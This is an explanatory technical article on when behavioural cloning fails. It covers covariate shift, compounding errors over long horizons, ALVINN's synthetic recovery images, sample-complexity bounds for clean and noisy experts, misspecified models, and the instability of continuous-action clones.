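# When to avoid behavioural cloning: long-term planning, sparse demonstrations and irreversible errors

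## What behavioural cloning is, and the three warnings against it

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behaviour. Someone who can already do the task, such as a driver or the operator of a robot arm, does it many times while a computer logs each situation and the person's action. A supervised learning algorithm, the same kind of program that learns to label photographs, then learns to predict the action from the situation. After training, the machine takes the actions the algorithm predicts. Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, it needs neither the reward nor the trials. That makes it inexpensive and simple, and engineers often try it first.

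For a car that has to keep its lane, the *state* is whatever bears on the next decision, such as the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend of the road ahead. A real system gets a camera image, which shows most of this but not all. The *action* is a steering angle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *expert* is the person or system whose behaviour the learner copies, here a human driver, who need not be especially good. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. A controller that steers 25 times a second makes 1,500 decisions in a minute, so T gets large quickly. A *rollout* is one run in which the learned policy steers.

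### Whose states the learner trains on

Write π\* for the expert's policy and π for the learner's. The loss ℓ(s, π) measures how badly the learner disagrees with the expert in state s. If the only choices are left and right, the loss can simply be 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one; for a steering angle, the squared difference will do. Finally, let d with a subscript stand for the distribution of states that a policy produces when it drives, averaged over the T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set two objectives side by side. Cloning solves

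$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

while the person who wants a working car would like to solve

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

Only the subscript differs. The first line averages the loss over states the expert visits, the second over states the learner visits. For a program that labels photographs the distinction is empty, since its answer to one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next. A steering policy does influence what comes next, and a little algebra shows what follows:

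$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)] \;+\; \sum_s \big(d_{\pi}(s)-d_{\pi^*}(s)\big)\,\ell(s,\pi).$$

Training reduces the first term on the right, and a test on held-out recordings measures it. The second term is the gap, which training does not reduce and the test does not measure. It is large when the learner spends time in states the expert rarely entered and acts badly there. It is zero if the learner's states match the expert's, or if the learner acts correctly wherever they differ.

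Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human driver is near the edge of the lane in 0.1% of recorded frames, and that the clone steers wrongly in 1% of central frames and 50% of edge frames. Its error rate on the human's frames is then about 1.05%. If its own small mistakes put it near the edge a fifth of the time, its error rate on the road is 10.8%, about ten times as high. A held-out set of 1,000 of the human's frames would contain about one from the edge, so the test would barely measure how the clone steers there.

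The second objective is hard to minimise directly. When the dynamics of the car and road are unknown, nobody can compute the learner's distribution of states in advance; as Ross and colleagues point out, one can only sample it by letting the policy drive. Changing the policy also changes the distribution over which the loss is averaged, which makes the optimisation harder. And computing the loss in a new state requires knowing what the expert would have done there. Behavioural cloning in the strict sense has no further contact with the expert or the environment after the demonstrations are collected, so it can't sample these states or find out what the expert would do in them.

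In a demonstration from Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), a person drives a kart around a video-game track, and a linear predictor learns to map screenshots to steering angles. The learned controller soon leaves the road, and it fails three or four times a lap. The usual causes in machine learning don't explain this. The predictor is rich enough for the task, its error on held-out data is close to its error on the training data, and a much larger set of recordings does not help. Failures drop to nearly zero when the same number of the driver's answers are collected in states the learner itself has reached. This last comparison is the convincing one because it changes where the examples come from while keeping their number fixed.

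Researchers call the mismatch between the two distributions *covariate shift*. When early mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, which lead to more mistakes, they call it *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still lists covariate shift among the main obstacles to trusting a cloned policy in deployment. The standard example in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, is a slightly misaligned grasp, which leaves the robot facing a scene that no demonstration contained. The same two problems appear in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), which covers sequences of decisions that involve no steering.

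### ALVINN and the edge of the road

Dean Pomerleau ran into this gap before anyone had written it down as two objectives. At Carnegie Mellon University, he developed ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network to steer an early self-driving vehicle, a converted Chevy van called the Navlab. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, credit him with the first observation of covariate shift in imitation learning.

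Pomerleau trained the first version, described in his 1988 paper *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads rather than on a human driver's steering. Because a program drew the pictures, it could show the road from many positions and angles, and the correct answer for each could be calculated from geometry as the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new simulated pictures, the network's answer was within two of the 45 steering units of the correct one about 90% of the time. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

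Pomerleau wanted to replace the drawings with real images taken while a person drove. He wrote that the network would then need examples of how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. Good drivers provide almost no examples of recovery, because the better they drive, the less often the van is near the verge.

By the time Pomerleau switched to training on human driving, drawing the synthetic scenes had become a burden. They took about six hours of computer time, and multi-lane or off-road scenes would have needed a far more elaborate generator. His *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes a way of creating the missing states from real camera images. Software shifts and rotates each image to make 14 more, each showing the road as it would look if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side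 or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each altered image, a simple steering model computes the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a simpler variant, with seven shifts to each side in steps of a quarter of a metre and no rotation.

The second problem was that on long straight stretches the network trained on nearly identical images and began to lose its ability to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 examples and swapped in the 15 newest at each step, choosing which old ones to discard so that the buffer stayed varied. After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's limit, and it went as far as half a mile on several kinds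 of road. At full speed and 25 images a second, half a mile takes around 2,250 steering decisions in a row, which is a long horizon for a network with five hidden units.

The fix worked because Pomerleau knew the camera's position relative to the ground, so he could compute how the road would look from another position, and because he could work out the correct steering for a displaced van without asking the driver. In the terms above, he guessed which states the learner would visit and supplied the expert's answers from a formula. Few tasks allow both, and nobody has a comparable formula for what a surgeon would do after a cut in the wrong place.

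The shifted images also covered only the kind of departure that Pomerleau had thought of. On one dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network drove well in the direction it was trained on but swerved from side to side in the other direction. It had learned to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting the images sideways could not have exposed this error, because the ditch moves along with the road.

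### The rule of thumb from 2018

Thirty years after the first ALVINN paper, Yue and Le (2018) summarised this sort of experience in a slide headed "When to use Behavioral Cloning?", part of *Imitation Learning*, their tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). On their website, *Imitation Learning Tutorial*, they told prospective attendees that they would assume no knowledge of reinforcement learning, so the slide should be read as advice for newcomers.

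| Use it when | Do not use it when |
| --- | --- |
| one-step deviations are not too bad | a one-step deviation can lead to catastrophic error |
| the behaviour to learn is reactive | the aim is to optimise a long-term objective, at least without a stronger model |
| the expert's trajectories "cover" the state space | |

The empty cell is also empty on the slide. People who quote the rule as three warnings have restated the coverage condition as a warning and added it to the other two. This seems fair, since failing to meet a condition for using a method is a reason to avoid the method.

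*Imitation Learning*, a later set of lecture slides under the same title, repeats the advice and credits Yue but omits the qualification about a stronger model, which makes the warning about long-term objectives unconditional. The qualification matters more now than it did in 2018, when policies were mostly small networks trained for one task. It is also vague, because "stronger" could mean a policy with more capacity and memory or a model of the environment that lets the learner look ahead, and these would help in different ways.

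ALVINN fits the slide fairly well. Road following is reactive, because the current image nearly determines the right steering angle. A small steering error on a quiet path does little harm if the next few decisions correct it, and the shifted images supplied the coverage. Where one of the conditions failed, Pomerleau planned or built something to supplement the road follower. At a fork, the 1988 network could produce two widely different directions at once and oscillate between them, since the image didn't show where the van was meant to go. He planned to add a map to choose the direction. For obstacles, he trained a separate network on laser range data and gave it priority over the road follower whenever it output a sharp turn.

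The warnings also describe separate problems, and fixing one can leave another in place. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between trees under a forest canopy. A pilot corrected it in the states it reached, which deals with covariate shift, and it flew nearly as well as the pilot. Its remaining crashes happened largely because it reacted only to what it could currently see, and its field of view was narrow. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Better coverage of states in the training data would do little to prevent this, because the policy had no memory of the tree.

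The slide gives no way to measure "not too bad" or "cover", and it puts the second term in quotation marks itself. Read strictly, the coverage condition would rule out cloning for nearly every task, since no finite set of recordings contains every state of a road. Yet Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did excellently on the benchmarks researchers were then using to test its more elaborate rivals. They argue that those tasks were easy because the learner's model could represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data would drive both the error and the gap towards zero. Someone deciding whether to use cloning for a particular task therefore needs answers to narrower questions than the slide's.

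- **How do errors grow during a rollout?** A car with a slight pull to the left may settle a few centimetres off centre or may drift steadily into the verge. The per-step error on recorded data can be identical in the two cases.
- **What do the data cover?** The states that count are the ones the learner will reach. Spencer and colleagues compare how often the learner visits a state with how often the expert did. If the ratio stays bounded, the recordings contain at least some evidence about recovery. If the learner reaches states the expert never entered, and its model cannot represent the expert exactly, they see no general remedy short of going back to the expert.
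- **Does the task need planning?** It does if the right action depends on consequences many steps away, or on a destination that the current observation does not show. Copying may still work if the expert did the planning and the learner can reproduce its results, so the presence of a long-term goal does not settle the matter.
- **What can a single error cost?** One way to put a number on this is to imagine the expert taking the wheel immediately after the mistake and to ask how much is already lost. After a half-metre drift in an empty lane the answer is almost nothing. The same drift beside an oncoming lorry may leave the expert nothing to save.

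## How errors add up over a long task

Many tasks consist of discrete choices, such as which way to turn at a junction or which word to write next. Each of the learner's actions then either matches the expert's or doesn't, and a short calculation puts an upper bound on the damage that mismatches can do over a whole run. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need a different calculation, which the next section gives.

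### The quadratic bound

Suppose that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total penalty when policy π makes all T decisions. Assume, for simplicity, that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t, in the states the expert visits at that step. The per-step error ε is the average of εₜ over all T steps, and we can estimate it by testing the learner on held-out recordings.

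Sokolov (2018) writes out the proof of Ross and Bagnell's bound in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*. The proof splits each step t into two cases. In the first, the learner has made no mistake before step t. It has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state the expert could have reached. It adds to the cost only if it makes its first mistake at step t, which happens with probability at most εₜ and adds at most 1.

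In the second case the learner has already made a mistake. It may be somewhere the expert never goes, so the proof assumes the full cost of 1. The probability of this case is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ₋₁, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Together the two cases give an extra cost at step t of at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, and adding up over all the steps gives

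$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i\;\le\;T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

The third expression shows where the square comes from. A mistake at step i counts once for every step from i to the end of the run, because it may spoil all of them.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, out of a maximum possible cost of 100. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the total cost would be Tε = 0.1. The bound assumes that the mistakes come at the start. If the learner is equally likely to disagree at every step, the third expression comes to 5.05, about half the bound.

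A task with three states shows that the expected cost can reach the full T²ε. Each run starts at a junction, where the expert takes action 1 to reach the right road, then takes action 2 at every remaining step. The expert never visits the wrong road, where action 1 would be correct. The clone has learned to take action 2 on either road, and it turns the wrong way at the junction in 10% of runs. Each action that differs from the expert's costs 1. With T = 100, the junction makes up 1% of the expert's steps, so the clone's error rate ε on held-out expert data is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. When the clone turns the wrong way, all 100 of its actions are wrong, so the expected cost per run is 10% of 100, or 10, which equals T²ε.

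An older example by Kääriäinen has no single fatal junction. A program labels the items of a sequence one after another, predicting each label from the one before. All the true labels in a sequence are the same, and the program repeats the previous label except for a flip with probability ε. In training the previous label is always correct, so the error rate is ε. At test time the program works from its own output, and one flip makes every later label wrong until another flip happens to undo it. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of wrong labels as

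$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 ,$$

which for small ε is close to T²ε/2. With the numbers above it is 4.7. In very long sequences the growth slows down, because flips cancel one another and the share of wrong labels settles at a half. The quadratic bound has a similar limit. No run can cost more than T, so T²ε carries information only while Tε is below 1. At an error of 0.1% it says nothing about tasks longer than 1,000 steps.

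The bound assumes that a learner never recovers from a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that if the learner has error ε in the states it reaches itself, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the total loss once the expert takes over, then the learner's loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. A later section estimates u, which is called the recoverability. In the worst case, u is about as large as T, so the extra loss can grow quadratically with T even for a learner trained on its own states.

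### Counting demonstrations instead of steps

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. In practice ε falls as demonstrations accumulate, and how fast it falls may itself depend on the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) therefore asked how much a clone loses after training on n complete demonstrations. They trained it with the *logarithmic loss*, which for each recorded action is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to that action:

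$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi\big(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)}\big).$$

Their theorem is about reward rather than cost, so from here on J(π) is the expected total reward. The *regret* is J(π\*) minus J(π̂), the amount by which the clone π̂ falls short of the expert. For a deterministic expert, in the form that Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

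$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;R\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Π is the set of policies the learner's model can represent, and |Π| is the number of policies in it, so log|Π| is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one. The expert's policy must be in this set, which is what *realisable* means. R is the difference between the best and worst possible total rewards for one run. δ is the probability of an unlucky set of demonstrations.

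The regret bound does not explicitly include the horizon, T. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the maximum total reward, R, is 1 however long the task takes. If it gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals T, and the regret grows at most in proportion to the horizon.

The proof is short when every policy in Π is deterministic. Suppose a policy has probability q of disagreeing with the expert somewhere in a run. The chance that it matches the expert in all n independent demonstrations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy with q above log(|Π|/δ)/n matches every demonstration is at most δ. Minimising the loss selects a policy that matches every demonstration, and at least one exists because the expert is in Π. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy leaves the expert's path in at most a fraction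 log(|Π|/δ)/n of runs, and it loses at most R in each of them.

Each demonstration here is one test, which a policy fails if it disagrees with the demonstration at any step. A longer run is a stricter test. For example, if 1,000 bits are enough to specify a policy, 10,000 demonstrations bring q down to about 7%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. For a network with billions of parameters, counting policies this way gives a bound far too loose to use as a number, but the bound still doesn't depend on the run length T.

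For policies that choose at random, the general proof also treats each run as a single observation. The probability of a complete run τ under policy π is

$$P^{\pi}(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms that describe the environment are the same for every policy. So minimising the logarithmic loss means finding the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood and have long known how fast it converges. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n on the squared *Hellinger distance*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the clone's runs and the expert's. If the two distributions are close, the average total rewards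 are close too. Comparing whole runs already includes everything that happens after an error, so there is no need to track errors from one step to the next.

Linear growth in the junction example is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound. A clone that has seen the right turn in n demonstrations might still turn the wrong way with probability of about 1/n. The junction is one step in T, so the per-step error ε is about 1/(nT). Substituting this into T²ε gives T/n, which is linear in T because, for a fixed number of demonstrations, ε gets smaller as the task gets longer.

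For a long task, evaluators should therefore report the share of held-out demonstrations in which the clone disagrees with the expert at least once. In the junction example, this share is 10%, even though the clone's accuracy is 99.9%.

### Where the growth comes back

The theorem assumes one policy for all time steps. If the policy instead has a separate rule for each step, each chosen from N candidates, then |Π| = N^T and log|Π| = T log N. The model then has T rules to learn, and each demonstration gives it only one example of each. If there is also reward at every step, so that R = T, the regret is of order T² log N / n.

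An expert that chooses its actions at random is also harder to copy, because the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action. With n demonstrations, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the leading term of the regret is R√(log|Π|/n). Reducing this term to x takes about R² log|Π|/x² demonstrations, which grows with T² if R = T.

| How the demonstrations needed grow with T | Reward only for success (R = 1) | Reward at every step (R = T) |
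| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic expert, one shared policy | no growth | T |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | T | T² |
| Random expert, one shared policy | no growth | T² |

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises the older view that, in the worst case, cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with T², while methods that consult the expert during training can manage with a number that grows with T. It also notes that when time steps share parameters and the total cost of a run is limited, even interactive methods cannot achieve a better rate than cloning with logarithmic loss. Most modern systems use the same network at every time step, so the first and third rows of the table usually apply. Human demonstrators vary their choices, so the third row applies to them.

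Foster, Block and Misra also tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They trained clones on runs of different lengths and measured the regret, which did not depend on run length in Walker2d and fell slightly with longer runs in BeamRider. These experiments support the theory in a setting where its assumptions are plausible, because the demonstrations came from trained networks, whose behaviour another network should be able to represent. Human demonstrations would be a harder test. Longer demonstrations also contain more recorded decisions, so the same number of them provides more data, and a project that pays demonstrators by the hour will still pay more for a longer task.

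### When the demonstrator slips

Sriraman and colleagues showed that the result depends on a clean expert. In their model the expert means to follow a good policy π\*, but at each step, with probability η, it takes an action from some noise distribution ν instead:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s).$$

The run then continues from the state the noisy action led to. The learner has only runs of this kind, and its goal is to do as well as the expert would without the noise.

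The theorem for clean experts still applies to such data, but it guarantees only that the clone will resemble the noisy expert. That is sufficient if the demonstrator's performance, slips included, is good enough. Matching the clean expert takes far more data. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations grows by a factor of about (1 − η)^−(T+2), even if the learner knows η and ν exactly. They also constructed tasks in which every method that uses only recordings needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with T.

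| Slip rate η | T = 50 | T = 200 | T = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 150 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 7.6 | about 24,000 |
| 5% | 14 | about 32,000 | about 2 × 10²² |

In a task where one slip takes the run off course for good, only a demonstration with no slips shows what the expert does near the end. At a slip rate of 5% per step, only about one in 28,500 demonstrations of 200 steps has no slips. Discarding the rest doesn't help, because almost nothing is left. This becomes a problem when the slip rate η exceeds about 1/T, where T is the number of steps, or roughly one slip per demonstration.

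This is a worst case, and errors do less damage in many tasks. When a driver drifts and then steers back, the demonstration includes the kind of recovery that Pomerleau had to create artificially for ALVINN. When estimating η for a real data set, it makes sense to count the slips that the demonstrator corrected separately from those that spoiled the rest of the run, because only the second kind resembles the worst case.

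If the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in states the learner has reached itself, the exponential factor disappears. A wrong answer no longer changes what happens next, because the learner's own action moves the run forward, and the errors average out over many answers. The number of rounds then grows only polynomially with the horizon. This general guarantee requires the noise to be known, as Di, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*. Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee for unknown noise that does not depend on the horizon, provided that the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action. A later section covers how to organise the questioning.

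They first tested this on arithmetic. A small language model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7), writing out the intermediate results. The expert was a trained model with nearly perfect accuracy. To make it noisy, they replaced each *token*, the unit of text a language model writes, with a random one with probability 0.2, and made every token after the first error random. With the clean expert, most methods worked, and plain cloning learned fastest. With the noisy expert, plain cloning and standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's output, had learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the expert. Their version of distillation reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that the student always writes its most probable token, so its own randomness doesn't lead it into unfamiliar situations.

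This noise is harsher than the noise in the theorem, because a single error ruins everything after it. About one in 1,000 demonstrations has 31 clean tokens in a row. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but few human demonstrators perform this badly.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, and the student was a version with 270 million. The researchers controlled the noise by changing the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random as it rises. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. With the noisy teacher, only one variant of their method learned anything, and cloning stayed at zero.

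The result with the clean teacher is more relevant to practice. Every method that gave feedback on the student's own output did substantially better than cloning, although in theory interaction has no worst-case advantage when the expert is clean. One likely reason is that the student is about a quarter of the teacher's size and cannot represent the teacher's policy exactly. The experiments are small, with three random seeds on GSM-8K, and can't separate this explanation from others.

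### When the model cannot represent the expert

Mismatch between learner and expert is common outside language models too. A human driver hears a siren that the camera doesn't record, or remembers a sign from a minute ago, while the learner has only the current image. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens in such cases, which they call *misspecified*. They compare the clone with the best policy the model can represent:

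$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\big(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)+\text{(a term that vanishes as } n\to\infty).$$

D_H² is the squared Hellinger distance between complete runs, and C is how many times worse than necessary the clone may be with unlimited data. For cloning with logarithmic loss, C can provably grow in proportion to T. If the model can give zero probability to an action the expert sometimes takes, there may be no finite C, because a single such action makes the loss infinite.

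An invented example shows how the loss can favour the worse policy. Suppose the model can represent only two policies for a 200-step task. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in one run in 1,000, of a kind it hasn't learned to handle, where it gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.37 at each step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9991 at every step of every run. The loss is slightly lower for B, but almost anyone would prefer A, because A leaves the expert's path in 0.1% of runs and B in 16.5%.

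B has the lower logarithmic loss. A's average loss per run is 0.001 × 200 × 1, or 0.2, because minus the logarithm of 0.37 is about 1. B's is 200 × 0.0009, or 0.18. More data only makes the choice of B more certain. In a task of 1,000 steps, B still has the lower loss, but it now goes wrong in 59% of runs, while A still goes wrong in 0.1%. A's loss is higher because it includes every bad step in A's rare failed runs, although each of those runs has already failed after the first few.

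The bound on lost reward grows somewhat more slowly than C. Rohatgi and colleagues take the square root of their bound to get a bound on regret, so if C grows in proportion to T, regret can grow with √T. At 200 steps, that is a factor of about 14, up to constants.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator keeps C constant without any new contact with the expert. It compares candidate policies by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole run, and it caps how much one run can count. Policy A's rare disasters would then count as a few lost runs instead of thousands of bad steps. Training a large network this way is impractical because it requires a search over pairs of policies and a product of T ratios. But choosing among a few trained clones takes little compute, so Rohatgi and colleagues suggest training several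 on separate parts of the data and using the ρ-estimator to select one. This makes an unlucky result less likely, though the growth with T remains.

They also prove that any method that adds up losses step by step, including some that consult the expert during training, must have a C that grows at least in proportion to T for some tasks. However, in the tasks they construct for this proof, the best policy's error is only 2 to the power −T, which is still negligible when multiplied by T. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee that C grows more slowly than T, but it doesn't imply that losses will be large. Their lower bound for plain logarithmic loss does not need such tiny errors.

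When a model cannot represent the expert's policy, interaction can still help if the model can represent something simpler, such as the expert's action values, meaning the total reward to expect after each possible action. Di and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Viano and co-workers that such a learner can efficiently match the expert's return by acting and consulting the expert.

### Finding out which case applies

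The theorems don't settle whether a particular clone's error rate stays constant over a run or rises because earlier errors cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure this in language models. Language models are a useful test because their basic training, predicting the next token of existing text, is behavioural cloning. They have usually had other training too, so the results don't isolate the effect of cloning.

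If every step succeeds with the same probability p, and a single error fails the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. This chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Under these assumptions, a long task is harder only because it requires a lower error rate per step.

To test whether the probability is constant, the researchers used a simple task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95% per turn to produce this result, well below the model's accuracy at the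 start.

The researchers then rewrote the conversation so far to include a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of inserted errors rose. Larger models also did worse after earlier mistakes, but recent models that write out their reasoning before answering did not. How errors compound therefore depends on how a model works as well as on how many steps it takes.

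The same experiment works with a clone that drives or plays a game, as long as mistakes during the test do no real harm. The tester starts some rollouts from ordinary states and others just after a deliberate wrong action, then compares the error rates over the following steps. Recorded data alone isn't enough for this, because someone has to judge what the right action would have been. If the two rates are similar, a longer task mostly gives the clone more chances to make mistakes. If the error rate jumps after the wrong action and stays high, the clone is close to Ross and Bagnell's worst case.

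When rollouts are impossible, comparing the clone's actions with the expert's on complete held-out demonstrations can sometimes replace them. If the clone and the expert are both deterministic, the share of demonstrations with any disagreement equals the share of rollouts in which the clone will leave the expert's path. This holds even if the model can't represent the expert, as long as the task stays the same. If 300 new demonstrations show no disagreement, the true share is below 1% with 95% confidence, however long the horizon. With human experts, the clone often fails this check harmlessly, because two people may take different but equally good actions somewhere in almost every long run. A failed check is then weak evidence of how well the clone will perform.

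A long task is therefore not in itself a reason to reject cloning. It becomes one when demonstrations typically contain a mistake that the demonstrator never corrects and the clone has to do better than the demonstrator. A long task is also a warning sign when the expert acts on information the model lacks, because a policy can then have a small average loss and still go wrong somewhere in most runs.

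## When actions are continuous: small errors that grow exponentially

A steering angle is a real number, so a clone's angle almost never equals the driver's exactly. Counting disagreements, as the previous section did, doesn't help because the clone disagrees at nearly every step. The outcome depends instead on the size of each error and how the vehicle responds to it.

Suppose the state of a machine is a single number x and its dynamics are

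$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t ,$$

where u is the action. Without any action, x moves 20% further from 0 at every step. The expert wants to keep x at 0 and would answer any deviation with u = −1.2x, which removes it in one step. In the demonstrations, however, x starts at 0 and nothing disturbs it, so every recorded state is 0 and every recorded action is 0. The policy "do nothing" fits these recordings perfectly, and its error on held-out recordings is also zero. Then a gust of wind moves x to 0.001. Since 1.2⁴⁰ is about 1,470, the deviation reaches about 1.5 within 40 steps, or 1.6 seconds at 25 decisions per second.

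Every policy u = −kx fits the recordings equally well, because all such policies output 0 at x = 0. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − k, so the deviation dies out if k is between 0.2 and 2.2 and grows if k is outside that range. Reacting too strongly therefore makes the deviation grow, just as not reacting does. At k = 2.5, x changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows by 30%. The demonstrations contain no information about k, and more of the same demonstrations would not help.

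### Stability with and without feedback

Control engineers call a system *stable* if the effect of a small disturbance dies away. It is *open-loop stable* if the effect dies away when the actions are fixed in advance, and *closed-loop stable* under a given policy if it dies away when that policy chooses the actions from the state. The machine above is open-loop unstable but closed-loop stable under the expert. A robot arm with a good position controller is usually open-loop stable, because the same sequence of target positions brings it to the same place even if it starts a centimetre to the left.

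The theorems in this section use a strong version of the idea. Take two runs of the same machine, one with states x and actions u, the other with states x̃ and actions ũ. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-\tilde x_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-\tilde x_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-\tilde u_k\| .$$

The effect of each action error shrinks by a factor of ρ per step. If every action is off by at most ε, the gap between the two runs never exceeds what remains of the starting gap plus Cε/(1 − ρ), however long they last. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the second term is 5ε.

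An engineer can estimate a machine's open-loop behaviour before training anything by replaying one recorded sequence of actions from two slightly different starting states. If the gap between the two runs halves every three steps, ρ is about 0.8. If it doubles every four steps, the machine is unstable and its growth factor is about 1.2, as in the example.

### A stable machine with an unstable clone

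In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that cloning can be unsafe even when the machine is open-loop stable and the expert keeps it closed-loop stable. They considered *simple* clones, meaning policies that have no memory, respond smoothly to the state, and are either deterministic or add noise that does not depend on the state. An ordinary neural network trained on squared error is one example.

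They constructed a family of tasks with smooth dynamics and smooth, deterministic experts, all stable in both senses. On these tasks, a learner with n demonstrations can bring its error on the expert's states down to some small εₙ. Yet for any algorithm that returns a simple policy, there is a task in the family on which the error during a rollout is at least

$$c\cdot\min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\},$$

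where c is a constant and L and M limit the slope and curvature of the policy. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. If the training error falls in proportion to 1/n, offsetting the growth at 200 steps takes 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

The proof relies on two machines that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. In one such pair, with the construction's parameter set to 0.4, the state consists of two numbers, p and q.

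$$\text{A:}\quad p_{t+1}=1.4p_t+0.6q_t+u_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=-0.6p_t+0.2q_t+v_t$$

$$\text{B:}\quad p_{t+1}=-0.9p_t+0.6q_t+u_t,\qquad q_{t+1}=0.2q_t+v_t$$

Both machines settle to zero without control input. A's expert applies u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p, while B's applies u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. In the relevant demonstrations p is always 0, so both experts apply u = −0.6q and v = 0. The machines respond in the same way, and the recordings are identical.

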